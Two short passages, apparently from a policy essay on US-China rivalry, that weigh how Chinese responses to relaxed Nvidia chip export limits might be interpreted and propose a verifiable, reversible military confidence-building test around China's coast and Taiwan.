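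Someone who thinks China is ambitious could say that it used the relaxation to pursue independence, while someone who thinks it is afraid could say that Chinese companies expected the United States to cut them off again and that the new limits proved them right. The sales were also an odd form of restraint, because Nvidia agreed in the August deal to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from them.

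A fairer test would use a military step that both sides could see and reverse. For example, the United States could keep its armed drone boats a fixed distance from China's coast for six months and ask the PLA to do the same around Taiwan. Satellites and patrol aircraft could check much of what each side did, which they can't do for a promise about software. But a refusal would not prove that Beijing wanted to dominate Asia, and a patient rival might comply while waiting for a larger concession.
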